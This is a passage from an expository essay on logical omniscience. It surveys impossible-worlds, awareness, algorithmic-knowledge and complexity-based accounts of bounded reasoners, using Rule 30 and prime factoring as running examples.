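A simpler way to get enough impossible worlds is to count any set of sentences as a world. For any two different statements A and B, there is a world where A is true and B is not. An agent can therefore know "A and B" without knowing A. This avoids omniscience, but the model no longer gives the agent any ability to reason.

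Requiring impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic causes a different problem, because the agent then knows everything that follows in that logic. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), add that a weaker logic may misdescribe how an agent reasons. For example, a program that searches for proofs using the rules of classical logic falls short of omniscience only because its resources are limited.

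We seem to need impossible worlds whose impossibility is hard to detect. David Lewis wrote in a letter that he often found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" and rejecting suppositions that led to "blatant impossibilities", but he admitted that he did not understand the distinction. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Bjerring made it precise by calling a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if deriving a contradiction from it takes at most one application of a rule of inference, and subtly inconsistent if it takes more.

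The sentences "A", "if A then B" and "not B" are blatantly inconsistent, because one step of inference gives B. The sentences "A", "B", "if A then (if B then C)" and "not C" are subtly inconsistent, because it takes two steps to derive C. A competent but limited agent should be able to rule out every blatantly impossible world while leaving some subtly impossible ones open. But Bjerring proved that if every world is complete, meaning that it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A, then there are no subtly impossible worlds.

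A three-step derivation shows why. Suppose an agent has computed that row 1 of Rule 30 is 000111000 and knows three conditionals: if row 1 is 000111000, then row 2 is 001100100; if row 2 is 001100100, then row 3 is 011011110; and if row 3 is 011011110, then row 4 is 110010001. Suppose also that there is a complete world where row 1 is 000111000 and all three conditionals are true, but row 4 is not 110010001. The claims that row 2 is 001100100 and that row 3 is 011011110 must each be either true or false in that world.

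| Row 2 is 001100100 | Row 3 is 011011110 | Conditional that gives a contradiction in one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes or no | From row 1 to row 2 |
| Yes | No | From row 2 to row 3 |
| Yes | Yes | From row 3 to row 4 |

The whole derivation takes three steps, but in every version of the world a single step is enough to expose a contradiction. A longer derivation would only add more steps where a contradiction could occur.

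Bjerring's general proof works in the other direction, starting from a complete world that contains no blatant inconsistency. Such a world never contains both A and "not A", and it contains "if A then B" exactly when the truth table for "if" allows, since one step would expose any mismatch. We treat the basic sentences in the world as true and all other basic sentences as false. Working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, we can then show that every sentence in the world is true under this assignment. The sentences can therefore all be true together, so the world is possible.

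The same reasoning applies to the impossible world where the centre cell of row 10⁹ is white. If every cell had the colour determined by the three cells above it, the centre cell would be black. So at least one cell in the pattern must conflict with the three above it.

This conflict is blatant in that exposing it takes one step, though finding it may take far more, since it could be in any of about 5 × 10¹⁷ cells. The model still fails despite this difficulty, because an agent who leaves this world open does not know what colour the rule gives that one cell, even given the colours of the three cells above. Anyone who knew Rule 30 would answer at once if asked about those four cells.

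Bjerring leaves open whether incomplete worlds would help. A world could contain row 1 and the three conditionals but nothing about rows 2, 3 and 4. It would contain no contradiction, but an agent who considered it possible would not know row 2, which is one step away. Requiring each world to contain whatever follows from its sentences in one easy step would fix this by adding row 2, but it would also add row 3, which is one step from row 2, and then row 4. The requirement brings back every consequence that a chain of easy steps can reach, including row 10⁹.

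Bjerring and Skipper show that this collapse does not depend on worlds. Anyone who believes every easy consequence of their beliefs believes all the consequences that easy steps can reach. A person who isn't omniscient must therefore miss an easy consequence somewhere. Jago accepted this in work published in 2013 and 2014, but argued that it is never determinate which easy consequence a person misses, so we could never justifiably accuse anyone of missing a particular one. Bjerring and Skipper reject this solution, and Rule 30 gives a reason to agree with them. If a perfectly competent person has just finished row 4 and stopped, row 5 is an easy consequence that they have definitely not worked out yet.

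### Counting the steps

Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, represents the work of inference explicitly. He wants a logic where knowledge is not closed under any rule of inference, but where an agent who knows the premises and the rule can infer the conclusion if they have the resources. A logic that describes only what an agent knows at a single moment cannot meet both requirements, so he adds formulas that describe what the agent will know after applying a particular rule at a particular cost.

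Suppose an agent knows "it is not the case that not A" and "if A then B". Rasmussen proves that the agent can come to know "A and B" by applying three rules in order. If we suppose that the rules cost 2, 3 and 1 units of time, the derivation looks like this:

| Rule | New knowledge | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the double negation | A | 2 |
| Infer B from A and "if A then B" | B | 5 |
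| Join A and B | "A and B" | 6 |

At the start, the agent knows none of the three results. An earlier logic by Ho Ngoc Duc could express that an agent would know something after some reasoning, but not how much, so it could not distinguish short derivations from long ones. Rasmussen's logic can distinguish them, assuming that the agent never forgets anything and that the world does not change while the agent is thinking.

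Bjerring and Skipper add an account of how reasoning changes the agent's open worlds. They allow impossible worlds of the most permissive kind and let each step of inference add sentences to them. If a world contains "if A then B" and "not B", for example, one step can add "not A". An agent can come to believe a statement within n steps if each open world either contains it already or can gain it within n steps. The steps add up, so an agent who needs one step to believe A, two to believe "if A then B" and one to combine them can believe B after four.

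This avoids the collapse because an agent who can reach a belief does not yet have it. With n = 1, someone who has just computed row 1 can reach row 2, but can reach row 3 only after inferring row 2.

The same account applies to a program whose output is about a billion steps away. Computing Rule 30 up to row 31,621 takes 999,950,883 cell updates. If each update counts as one step under the agent's rules and there is no shorter route, an agent with n = 100 cannot reach the colour of the centre cell in that row, but an agent with n = 10⁹ can. The work would take nearly 32 years at one update a second, and about one second on a computer that makes a billion updates a second.

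Step counts also help explain the case of a person who seems to gain beliefs just by buying a faster computer. For Bjerring and Skipper, the purchase increases n, but the person gains the beliefs only when they use the machine. Step counts also show how a distant row can stay out of reach even though every step is easy. Someone could lead the agent to row 31,621 by asking about one cell at a time, and the agent would answer each question immediately, but it would take about a billion questions.

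Bjerring and Skipper state that a consequence more than n steps away is beyond the agent's reach. This holds only if none of the agent's other beliefs provides a shorter route, as Wolfram's formula for Rule 150 does. Someone who knows the formula and someone who knows only the rule's definition know the same program, but in n steps the first can reach outputs that the second can't.

Solaki extends a similar logic with impossible worlds to track the resources an agent uses in reasoning. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) also gives agents a budget, but the budget is for observations. Someone who already has the rule and the starting row needs no more observations to determine row 10⁹, so this budget doesn't limit what they know about it. To represent their ignorance of that row, a logic has to account for the resources that inference uses.

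Counting the steps in a derivation still leaves out the work of finding it. For Bjerring and Skipper, an agent can reach a conclusion if some chain of at most n steps leads to it. Counting steps works well for running a program, because the program determines what to do next. Someone looking for a proof has to choose, and as in Gödel's problem, there may be far too many candidates to try. An agent with n = 100 would count as able to reach any theorem with a 100-step proof, even if finding that proof meant trying most of the other chains first.

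## Stored belief and computed belief, 1984 to 2007

Whether an agent finds a derivation depends on how it searches, so a theory of what the agent believes may have to describe its search procedure. Computer scientists reached that idea in stages, starting with a distinction between two kinds of belief. In 1984 Hector Levesque, who studied systems that store facts and answer questions about them, proposed a logic with separate symbols for explicit and implicit belief. An explicit belief is a statement the agent holds or can produce on demand. An implicit belief is a statement that follows from what the agent holds, whether or not the agent can derive it.

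With this distinction, both yes and no can be right answers to the Rule 30 question. If the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black, someone who has memorised the rule and the starting row believes this implicitly but not explicitly.

Logical omniscience is harmless in a theory of implicit belief alone. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) note that a system's designer can ascribe knowledge to its parts from outside, without supposing that the parts compute that knowledge or could answer questions about it. A theory of explicit belief is harder to construct, because it has to specify which implicit beliefs are also explicit.

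Levesque's answer used "situations", which resemble possible worlds except that a sentence can be true, false, both or neither in a situation. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. Suppose an agent believes that row 1 of Rule 30 is 000111000, and also that either row 1 is not 000111000 or row 2 is 001100100. In a situation where the claim about row 1 is both true and false, both beliefs are true even if the claim about row 2 is not. The agent can therefore hold both beliefs without explicitly believing that row 2 is 001100100.

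Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, reports Moshe Vardi's 1986 objection that Levesque's agents are still perfect reasoners, but in a weaker system called relevance logic. This limit is odd for someone running a program, because the agent can miss the single easy step from row 1 to row 2 yet must believe everything it can derive in relevance logic, however long the derivation.

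### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, started from the idea that people have to be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. In the logic that they set out fully in *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), an agent has ordinary open worlds and also a set of sentences that it is aware of:

An agent explicitly believes A if and only if A is true in every open world and the agent is aware of A.

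An agent explicitly believes a sentence when it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. The set of sentences an agent is aware of can contain any sentences, so the agent can be aware of A without being aware of A's consequences. Explicit belief is therefore not closed under logical consequence.

The definition works well when only attention is missing. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give the example of a woman who isn't thinking about the colour of her phone while she reads a cookbook, but knows it and can answer at once if asked. The definition also suits people who lack a concept. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

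The holder of Rule 30, however, lacks only the result of a calculation. Suppose somebody asks them, "Is the centre cell of row 10⁹ black?" They are now aware of the sentence, and it is true in all their open worlds, so by the definition they explicitly believe it. The logic predicts that they will correctly answer yes as soon as they hear the question, but in fact they don't know the answer.

Fagin and Halpern left the meaning of "aware" open, so we could avoid this result by taking it to mean "able to work out whether the sentence is true in the time available". The sentence about row 10⁹ would then be outside the set, so the person would not explicitly believe it. But to decide which sentences belong in the set, we would already need to know what the person can work out.

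Some seemingly harmless restrictions on awareness also bring back a form of closure. Suppose that anyone aware of a sentence is aware of its parts. A person who explicitly believes A and "if A then B" is aware of the conditional, and so of B. They also implicitly believe B, because it follows from A and the conditional, so they explicitly believe B. If they start with row 0 and a separate conditional for each later row, the same argument shows that they explicitly believe every row on the list without any computation.

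Another logic in Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. The clusters can contradict each other, and an agent can miss a conclusion because its premises are in different clusters. This represents Hacking's example of someone who has never put two premises together. The logic doesn't help once the rule and the starting row are in the same cluster, because the agent then believes everything that follows from them.

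Kubono and Tojo revised the definition of explicit knowledge in December 2025, using an example from a geometry exam. Two students who have learned the same facts are asked whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof needs the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. One student doesn't have the theorem in mind, so she cannot show that this angle and another add up to 60 degrees, which is a step in the proof. But she explicitly knows the answer under Fagin and Halpern's definition, because the question has made her aware of "the angle is 30 degrees" and this follows from facts she has learned.

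In Kubono and Tojo's logic, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they differ only in sentences that the agent is unaware of. The student therefore cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the intermediate result is false. In that second world, she could not rule out a third, where the angle is not 30 degrees. The logic links these steps and treats the third world as possible for her, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

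This also gives the right result for a person who knows Rule 30 and has not thought about the cells between row 0 and row 10⁹. But its explanation is still incomplete, because explicit and implicit knowledge coincide in this logic for anyone who is aware of everything. A person who had considered whether each of those cells is black, but had not computed any of them, would count as knowing the colour of the last one. Kubono and Tojo say they do not aim to cover such cases, and give the example of a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

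### Algorithmic knowledge

In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, made the agent's procedure part of the model. Each agent has a local state with two parts, its data and an algorithm. The data are what the agent has observed or stored. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data, and always stops with one of three answers:

| Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | The agent knows that the sentence is true |
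| No | The agent does not know that the sentence is true |
| ? | The agent cannot work out whether it knows this |

The agent has algorithmic knowledge of A if and only if its algorithm answers "Yes" when given A. A "No" does not mean that A is false. For example, an agent that has not seen a coin land can answer "No" to both "it landed heads" and "it landed tails".

The algorithm has to be in the local state because it is too weak to require only that a correct algorithm exists. If one algorithm always answers Yes and another always answers No, then one of them is right about any question of the form "do I know A?", and anybody could run either. But a person who doesn't know which one to use can't find the answer from them.

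As defined so far, algorithmic knowledge is a kind of belief, because an algorithm can answer Yes to something false. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it answers Yes to A only when the agent implicitly knows A, and No only when the agent does not. An agent implicitly knows A when A is true in every world compatible with the agent's local state. If the algorithm is sound, everything the agent algorithmically knows is true.

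Soundness is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound. A complete algorithm never answers "?". If an agent's algorithm is both sound and complete, the agent's algorithmic knowledge is the same as its implicit knowledge, so the agent is logically omniscient. Halpern and colleagues suggest treating an agent as more expert the less often it has to answer "?".

The awareness logic becomes a special case. If the algorithm is sound, and we count an agent as aware of A when its algorithm answers Yes or No, then algorithmic knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. Levesque's logic can also supply an algorithm. A computer can quickly check whether explicit belief in one sentence guarantees explicit belief in another when the sentences have a certain standard form. A database could answer Yes to a query that passes this test and "?" to any other. Its answers would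 be sound but incomplete, because the test misses some ordinary logical consequences of what the database contains.

### Two agents with the same program

Suppose that Ada and Ben both have the rule and the starting row of Rule 30, and nothing else. Ada's algorithm can make 10⁶ cell updates per question, and Ben's can make 10¹². Asked whether the centre cell of row t is black, each algorithm works out the cost of reaching that row, t² + 2t. If the cost is over budget, it answers "?". Otherwise it computes every row up to t and answers Yes if the cell is black and No if it is white. (The cost of the initial check is small enough to ignore.)

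| Row | Updates needed | Ada (10⁶) | Ben (10¹²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | No | No |
| 4 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 999 | 999,999 | Yes or No | Yes or No |
| 1,000 | 1,002,000 | ? | Yes or No |
| 999,999 | 999,999,999,999 | ? | Yes or No |
| 10⁹ | about 10¹⁸ | ? | ? |

Both algorithms are sound. The cell in row 2 is white, so neither agent knows that it is black, and the answer No is correct. If asked whether that cell is white, both would answer Yes.

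Ada and Ben have the same implicit beliefs about the pattern, including the colour of every cell, because the same program generates all their open worlds. Their algorithmic knowledge is the same up to row 999. From row 1,000 to row 999,999, only Ben has any, and beyond that neither does. Ben's budget is a million times larger than Ada's, but he gets only about a thousand times further down the pattern, because the work needed to reach row t grows as t².

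The example also shows why Halpern and colleagues needed the third answer. Suppose Ada's algorithm answered No whenever it ran out of steps. If the cell in row 10⁹ is black, Ada implicitly knows this, so answering No would make her algorithm unsound, even though "No, I don't know that it's black" would be an honest reply in ordinary English.

The budgets apply to a single question because the model divides time into rounds, and an algorithm must answer within one round. A modeller has to spread a longer computation over several rounds. If Ada can save her work, a million rounds of 10⁶ updates give her the 10¹² that Ben makes in one round. Her algorithmic knowledge grows from round to round, while her implicit beliefs about the pattern stay the same.

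Halpern and colleagues apply the same distinction to encrypted messages. Two people receive the same message, but only one has the secret key. In many modern systems, the encrypted text and the public encryption method together determine the original text, so both people implicitly know what it says. Only the person with the key has a practical algorithm for reading it. Agents can also differ in both data and algorithm. An expert blackjack player remembers cards from earlier rounds, which a beginner ignores, and uses a better method to decide whether to take another card.

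Engineers often have algorithmic knowledge in mind when they talk about what a machine knows. They may specify that computer A should stop sending a message once A knows that computer B has received it. In practice, A keeps sending until an acknowledgement arrives from B. A might already have enough information to infer that B received the message, for example from something a third computer sent, but it normally doesn't check.

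### Comparing four approaches

In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) compared four ways to represent an agent that isn't logically omniscient. The syntactic approach lists the sentences that the agent knows. The others are awareness, algorithmic knowledge and Hintikka's impossible worlds.

In one sense, all four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences, even one that includes "A and B" but not A, or both A and "not A", each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. This is immediate for the syntactic approach. An algorithm can answer Yes to exactly those sentences, and an impossible-worlds model can have a single open world where exactly those sentences are true.

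The awareness model needs the trick of giving the agent no open worlds. Every sentence is then true in all of the agent's open worlds, because there are none where it could be false, so the agent implicitly believes everything. The awareness set selects the sentences on the list.

Halpern and Pucella showed that this equivalence fails if the agent must leave at least one possible world open. No possible world makes both A and "not A" true, so an agent in an awareness model or an impossible-worlds model can no longer know both. These two approaches also stop being equivalent to each other. In an awareness model, an agent can know that she knows A without knowing A, because she can be aware of the longer sentence and not the shorter one. This cannot happen in an impossible-worlds model with a possible world among the open ones. The two approaches again express the same states if we also require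 that everything known is true, by always including the actual world among the open ones. Lists and algorithms are unaffected because neither depends on which worlds are open.

Adding probability makes the difference much larger. The usual way is to give each open world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the open worlds where it is true. This rules out the trick with no open worlds, because there would be no weights to add up to 1.

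In an awareness model, every open world is a possible world, so the probabilities obey the usual axioms. For Ada and Ben, the probability that the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black is therefore still 1 or 0. Changing Ada's awareness set can stop her from explicitly knowing this probability, but it cannot change the probability to one half.

An impossible-worlds model can easily represent a credence of one half about the cell in row 10⁹, by giving weight 0.5 to a world where the cell is black and 0.5 to a world where it is white. But Halpern and Pucella proved that if all the open worlds may be impossible, the only remaining constraint on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. For example, give weight 0.5 to a world where "the cell is black" is true, 0.3 to one where its negation is true, and 0.2 to one where neither is true. The weights add up to 1, but the probabilities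 of the sentence and its negation add up to only 0.8. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer one half to any other number.

Halpern and Pucella suggest a way to choose the impossible worlds for a particular problem. The modeller picks the few sentences that matter, includes a world for every way of making them true or false, and removes the worlds that fail some test the agent can carry out. In their example, the sentences state that particular numbers are prime. A simple test could establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is.

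For Ada and Ben, the sentences could give the colours of the centre cells in rows 1,000, 999,999 and 10⁹. Each of the eight combinations of colours is a world, and Ada cannot rule out any of them. Ben can compute the first two cells, which leaves him with two worlds that differ only in row 10⁹. If each agent gives equal weight to the remaining worlds, Ada has credence one half that each of the three cells is black, while Ben has credence one half only for the cell in row 10⁹. This combines the advantages of two approaches, since Ben's algorithm determines which worlds he leaves open and those worlds provide his credences.

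### Whether a procedure explains what an agent knows

The main objection to these logics is that they record which consequences an agent knows without explaining why it knows those and not others. Halpern and Pucella themselves raise the question of where a modeller's list, awareness set or algorithm comes from, which they say the modeller must answer. Their result about expressive power strengthens the objection. Each approach can fit any finite list of known sentences, so a fit with a particular agent does not explain why the agent knows what it does. Halpern and colleagues had already accepted that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own if the algorithm can be anything.

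The reply is that the choice of algorithm explains what Ada knows. Her algorithm takes a few lines to describe, and from that description and her budget we can work out that she can answer questions about row 999 but not row 1,000. A list of the cells she knows would contain the same facts but wouldn't explain why they stop at row 999.

Halpern and Pucella give a practical example from computer security. Engineers often test a communication system against an imaginary eavesdropper who can take apart intercepted messages and decrypt any message whose key they have, but cannot break a code. Suppose the eavesdropper intercepts a letter encrypted with key 1, and another message that contains key 1 but is encrypted with key 2. An eavesdropper who has key 2 can decrypt the second message, obtain key 1 and then read the letter, but without key 2 they can read neither. The rules explain both outcomes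 and also apply to messages that nobody has sent yet.

Kurt Konolige had already used such rules in his 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, where agents have a stock of basic beliefs and a set of inference rules that may be too weak to derive every consequence. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, later built a logic in which such rules define what an agent explicitly knows. Lorini and Song (2022) calculate what an agent is aware of from its stored beliefs, so the modeller no longer has to supply the awareness set separately. This explains which concepts an agent has, but not why Ada stops at row 999, which depends on her budget.

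The reply is convincing when we can identify the algorithm without first looking at the agent's answers. We can often do this for a computer by reading its code, but we usually can't for a person, and then the difficulty Stalnaker raised about idealized logics returns. Halpern and Pucella describe someone who wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message but doesn't know the eavesdropper's method. They recommend an awareness model or a plain list here, neither of which explains the eavesdropper's knowledge. They also point out that someone who doesn't know whether a number is prime need not be using any particular algorithm. To model this person's ignorance algorithmically, we would have to interpret "knows that the number is prime" as "knows it according to this test".

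Soundness is also a weak test for mathematical questions, because a lucky guess can pass it. Consider an algorithm that, without computing anything, answers Yes to "the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black" and "?" to everything else. If the cell is black, it is black in every open world, so the algorithm is sound and an agent who has it counts as knowing the colour, even if whoever wrote it was guessing. A similar guess about a coin toss would fail the test, because the agent's open worlds would include one where the coin landed the other way. Requiring answers to a wider range of mathematical questions would expose the guessing, since an algorithm that answered "black" for every row would be wrong about nearly half of the first billion.

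## Knowing as answering a question in reasonable time, 1991 to 2018

An algorithm that guesses one cell of Rule 30 correctly will fail when asked about enough other cells. What an agent knows may therefore depend on the range of questions it can answer and how quickly it can do so. Stalnaker's 1991 puzzle shows why a single question can be a poor test of what an agent knows.

### Information that can guide action

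In Stalnaker's theory, a belief is information available to guide what a person does. Someone who believes P is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal give the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. The driver believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, even if they have never put this into words. By the same standard, someone who has worked out row 4 of Rule 30 believes that the row has fewer than a hundred black cells. They have no belief about the centre cell of row 10⁹, because nothing they have worked out would help them bet on its colour.

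The theory needs a standard for how available the information has to be, and Stalnaker had difficulty with this. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, for example by rewriting the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Finding the prime factors of 1591 is harder, because someone who tries the primes in order will fail eleven times before reaching 37. But 43 and 37 are both prime, so the answers to the two questions have the same content.

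Suppose a person can check that 37 × 43 = 1591 but cannot find the prime factors of 1591 in the time allowed. Whether they can answer a question about the factors then depends on how we ask it. We could report only which question they can answer, but that would leave open whether they know what the factors are. Stalnaker wanted to use people's ability to answer questions to establish what they know even when nobody is asking.

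Aaronson adds that the facts people can access quickly are not always ones they have met before. You have probably come across the fact that 91 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), but you may need a moment to remember it. You can see at once that 83,190 is composite, even though you have probably never thought about that number.

Part of Stalnaker's solution was to divide a person's beliefs into fragments, separate belief states that guide different actions. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo later developed this into a table of which information a person can use for which task. In one of their examples, two people who can both spell "dreamt" try to think of an English word that ends in MT, and only one succeeds. The other could correctly answer "Is 'dreamt' an English word that ends in MT?" but cannot use the same information to come up with the word.

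Fragments describe the puzzle about 1591 fairly well, since checking a product and finding factors are different tasks. They help less with a long calculation, because each fragment is still a set of possible worlds and closure holds within it. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal therefore turns to a computational model of knowledge. Soysal objects that people still know the axioms while trying to prove a theorem. Someone working through Rule 30 likewise has the rule and the starting row in mind the whole time.

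*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a different explanation, based on one of Stalnaker's examples. A machine receives two whole numbers, and separate components record whether each is odd. Together these records determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on that information until an engineer adds an XOR gate to combine them. Stalnaker took the example to support fragmentation, but we can also describe the machine as having all its information in one place and lacking a processing step. This description fits the person who has memorised Rule 30 much better, because they still have about 10¹⁸ steps to compute, each consisting of one OR and one XOR.

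### Belief relative to a question

In *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, Yalcin (2018) tries to limit closure by making belief relative to a question. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Relative to that question, a person can believe only propositions that answer it, at least in part. For example, "What is the three-digit security code on this card?" divides the worlds into 1,000 groups, and "Is the code prime?" divides them into two. The card's owner can believe that the code is 107 relative to the first question, yet have no belief relative to the second.

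A finer division takes more bits to represent. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, rounded up, so dividing the possibilities by the code takes 10 bits, and dividing them by whether the code is prime takes 1. On Yalcin's account, people miss consequences of their beliefs because they lack the resources to divide the possibilities finely enough.

Kipper and colleagues object that closure still holds within each question. "The code is prime" partly answers the question "What is the code?" because it narrows the 1,000 possibilities to 168. So anyone who believes, relative to that question, that the code is 107 must also believe, relative to the same question, that the code is prime.

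The objection applies to generating programs too. Suppose a rule and a starting row generate a world and fix everything in it, and the question is which rule and row they are. Some combinations make the centre cell of row 10⁹ black and others make it white, so "the cell is black" is a partial answer. If the cell is black, anyone who believes the correct complete answer also counts as believing that the cell is black.

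Stalnaker's own example is even harder for the model. In every possible world, the product of 43 and 37 is 1591, and the prime factors of 1591 are 43 and 37. Each of his questions therefore puts all the worlds into a single group, so the two questions are identical in the model.

Kipper and colleagues also argue that the number of bits in an answer often doesn't reflect how hard it is to find. A chess position takes about 133 bits to describe, yet a player can see it at a glance. The answer to "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes only one bit, but the player may never work it out. In Rule 30, the nine cells of row 4 take 9 bits to record and 24 cell updates to compute, while the centre cell of row 10⁹ takes 1 bit and about 10¹⁸ updates.

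Their alternative uses the agent's algorithm, as the logic of algorithmic knowledge does, but connects it to action. A person believes something if, in the circumstances normal for that belief, they would use an algorithm that leads them to act on it in the time available. This helps explain why beliefs tend to come in groups. The usual way to check whether 294 is divisible by 6 includes checking whether it is divisible by 2, so people who believe the first normally believe the second, though someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might not.

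A lot then depends on which circumstances count as normal. Someone who can multiply 43 by 37 but can't factor 1591 may or may not know that its prime factors are 43 and 37, depending on which of these tasks we associate with that belief. But the alternative does allow for the effort that calculation takes, and so far there is no easy way to do this in a question-based theory. *Idle Questions* (2024), which Kipper co-wrote, argues that a more recent question-based theory by Daniel Hoek has very similar problems with omniscience.

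### Knowing how to answer a family of questions

In 2011, Aaronson had instead considered questions such as "Do you know Spanish?" and "Do you know the rules of bridge?" He noticed that they are about whether someone has an internal algorithm for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions, rather than about any particular fact, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". He treats this knowledge of how to answer as more basic than knowledge of single facts.

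Stalnaker's two questions belong to different families. "Is 43 × 37 = 1591?" is a case of "Is x × y = z?", which anyone who learned multiplication at school can answer fairly quickly, even for long numbers. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" is a case of "What are the prime factors of z?", and people can know how to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor.

There is a danger that omniscience will return in another form. If you know how to compute f(x) and g(x) quickly, you presumably also know how to compute their sum, or to feed the result of one into the other. By combining abilities in this way without limit, an agent might end up able to compute anything. Aaronson shows that this need not happen, using a result that Alan Cobham published in 1965. Cobham gave axioms for the "efficiently computable" functions of whole numbers that do not mention machines or running times. In the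 version Aaronson uses, with |x| for the number of binary digits in x, they are roughly as follows:

- **Constants.** Every constant function is efficiently computable, and so is every function that is zero for all but finitely many inputs.
- **Basic functions.** These include addition, multiplication, finding |x|, reading or flipping one binary digit, and raising 2 to the power |x|².
- **Pairing.** If f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is the pair of them.
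- **Composition.** If f(x) and g(x) are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)).
- **Bounded recursion.** Suppose f is efficiently computable and f(x) never has more binary digits than x. Then starting from x and applying f again and again is efficiently computable too, with |k| − 1 repetitions for any given number k.

The functions we can build from these axioms are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Composing two polynomial-time functions gives another one. For example, if g takes about n³ steps on an n-digit input, its output has at most about n³ digits. If f takes about as many steps as the square of its input's length, then calculating f(g(x)) takes at most about n⁶ steps.

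Repetition is riskier, because the number of repetitions can grow with the input. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so squaring a 100-digit number 100 times gives a result with about 10³² digits. The last axiom prevents this by allowing repetition only for functions that never lengthen their input. Each repetition then takes polynomial time, and k is short enough that all the repetitions together do too.

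The axioms are also strong enough to cover every polynomial-time program. To show this, we can let x encode the complete state of a computer, with some blank memory, and let f carry out one step of its program, so that repeating f runs the program. The basic function that raises 2 to the power |x|² supplies a k that allows |x|² repetitions. Applying it twice allows about |x|⁴, and applying it enough times allows any polynomial-time program to finish.

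Aaronson admits that this function and the limit on length may seem to build polynomial time into the definition. But in the 1990s Daniel Leivant, and separately Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, defined the same class of functions without either.

An agent that could compute everything in this class could not compute anything more by combining its abilities, and it would still be far from omniscient. For instance, it could not play chess perfectly on an n × n board, because that provably takes exponential time. The axioms also don't allow simulating Rule 30 up to row t when t is written in digits, because the number of repetitions can grow only as a power of the number of digits. If Wolfram is right that there is no real shortcut, no other method in the class will give the centre column either. The formula for a column of Rule 150, however, is in the class, because it only has to count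 the zeros at the end of a binary number.

### Three objections

Aaronson raises three objections to his own account. One is that an agent who can already compute every polynomial-time function seems to have no new algorithms to learn. He replies that people can have an ability without knowing it. They may not know a suitable algorithm, or they may know one without realising what it computes. For example, many people could count the zeros at the end of a binary number, but few would know that this gives the colours of a column in Rule 150.

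A full theory would then have to explain what people know about algorithms, which brings back part of the original problem. Aaronson still thinks this is progress, because some failures of omniscience can be explained without knowing which algorithms people know. For example, if there is no fast way to factor large numbers, that alone would explain why people don't know the factors.

Another objection is that a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a case of "Is N composite?", which people find very hard for large N. It is also a case of "Is N composite, if N ends in 0?", which is trivial. Aaronson suggests that a person can answer a question if they know a fast algorithm for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

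This works well for Rule 30. Suppose someone asks for the colour of the cell in row 10⁹ that is 999,999,993 places to the right of the centre. Most people would find this as hopeless as the question about the centre cell. But the cell lies on the eighth diagonal, for which Nersissian found a formula, so anyone who knows the formula and notices the diagonal can work out the colour from the row number.

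The remaining objection concerns questions of a fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, so the problem is formally easy. The axiom for constants makes the Rule 30 question about row 10⁹ formally easy too. The constant functions "always black" and "always white" are both efficiently computable, and one of them gives the right answer.

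Aaronson gives the standard reply that such enormous constants rarely matter in practice, so explanations based on how the work grows are usually reliable. Growth explains why distant rows of Rule 30 are hard in general, but it doesn't determine the row where a particular person's knowledge stops. That depends on the person's budget, as it did for Ada and Ben.

Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he doesn't know whether a satisfactory theory is possible. He claims success only for the limiting case in which the questions grow without bound. He compares this to physics, where researchers may understand something like the entropy of gravity only in an extreme case, such as a black hole, and have to start from there.

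### The first prime after the largest known one

Aaronson uses the same distinction to ask what it means to know a number. According to Prime Pages' *The Largest Known Primes*, the largest known prime in July 2026 was 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1. It has 41,024,320 decimal digits. Luke Durant discovered it, and the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search announced it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Amateur Mathematician Discovers the Largest Known Prime Number*. On 12 October 2024, a conclusive test showed that the number was prime, according to IFLScience's *Record for Largest Known Prime Number Broken by Amateur Mathematician*.

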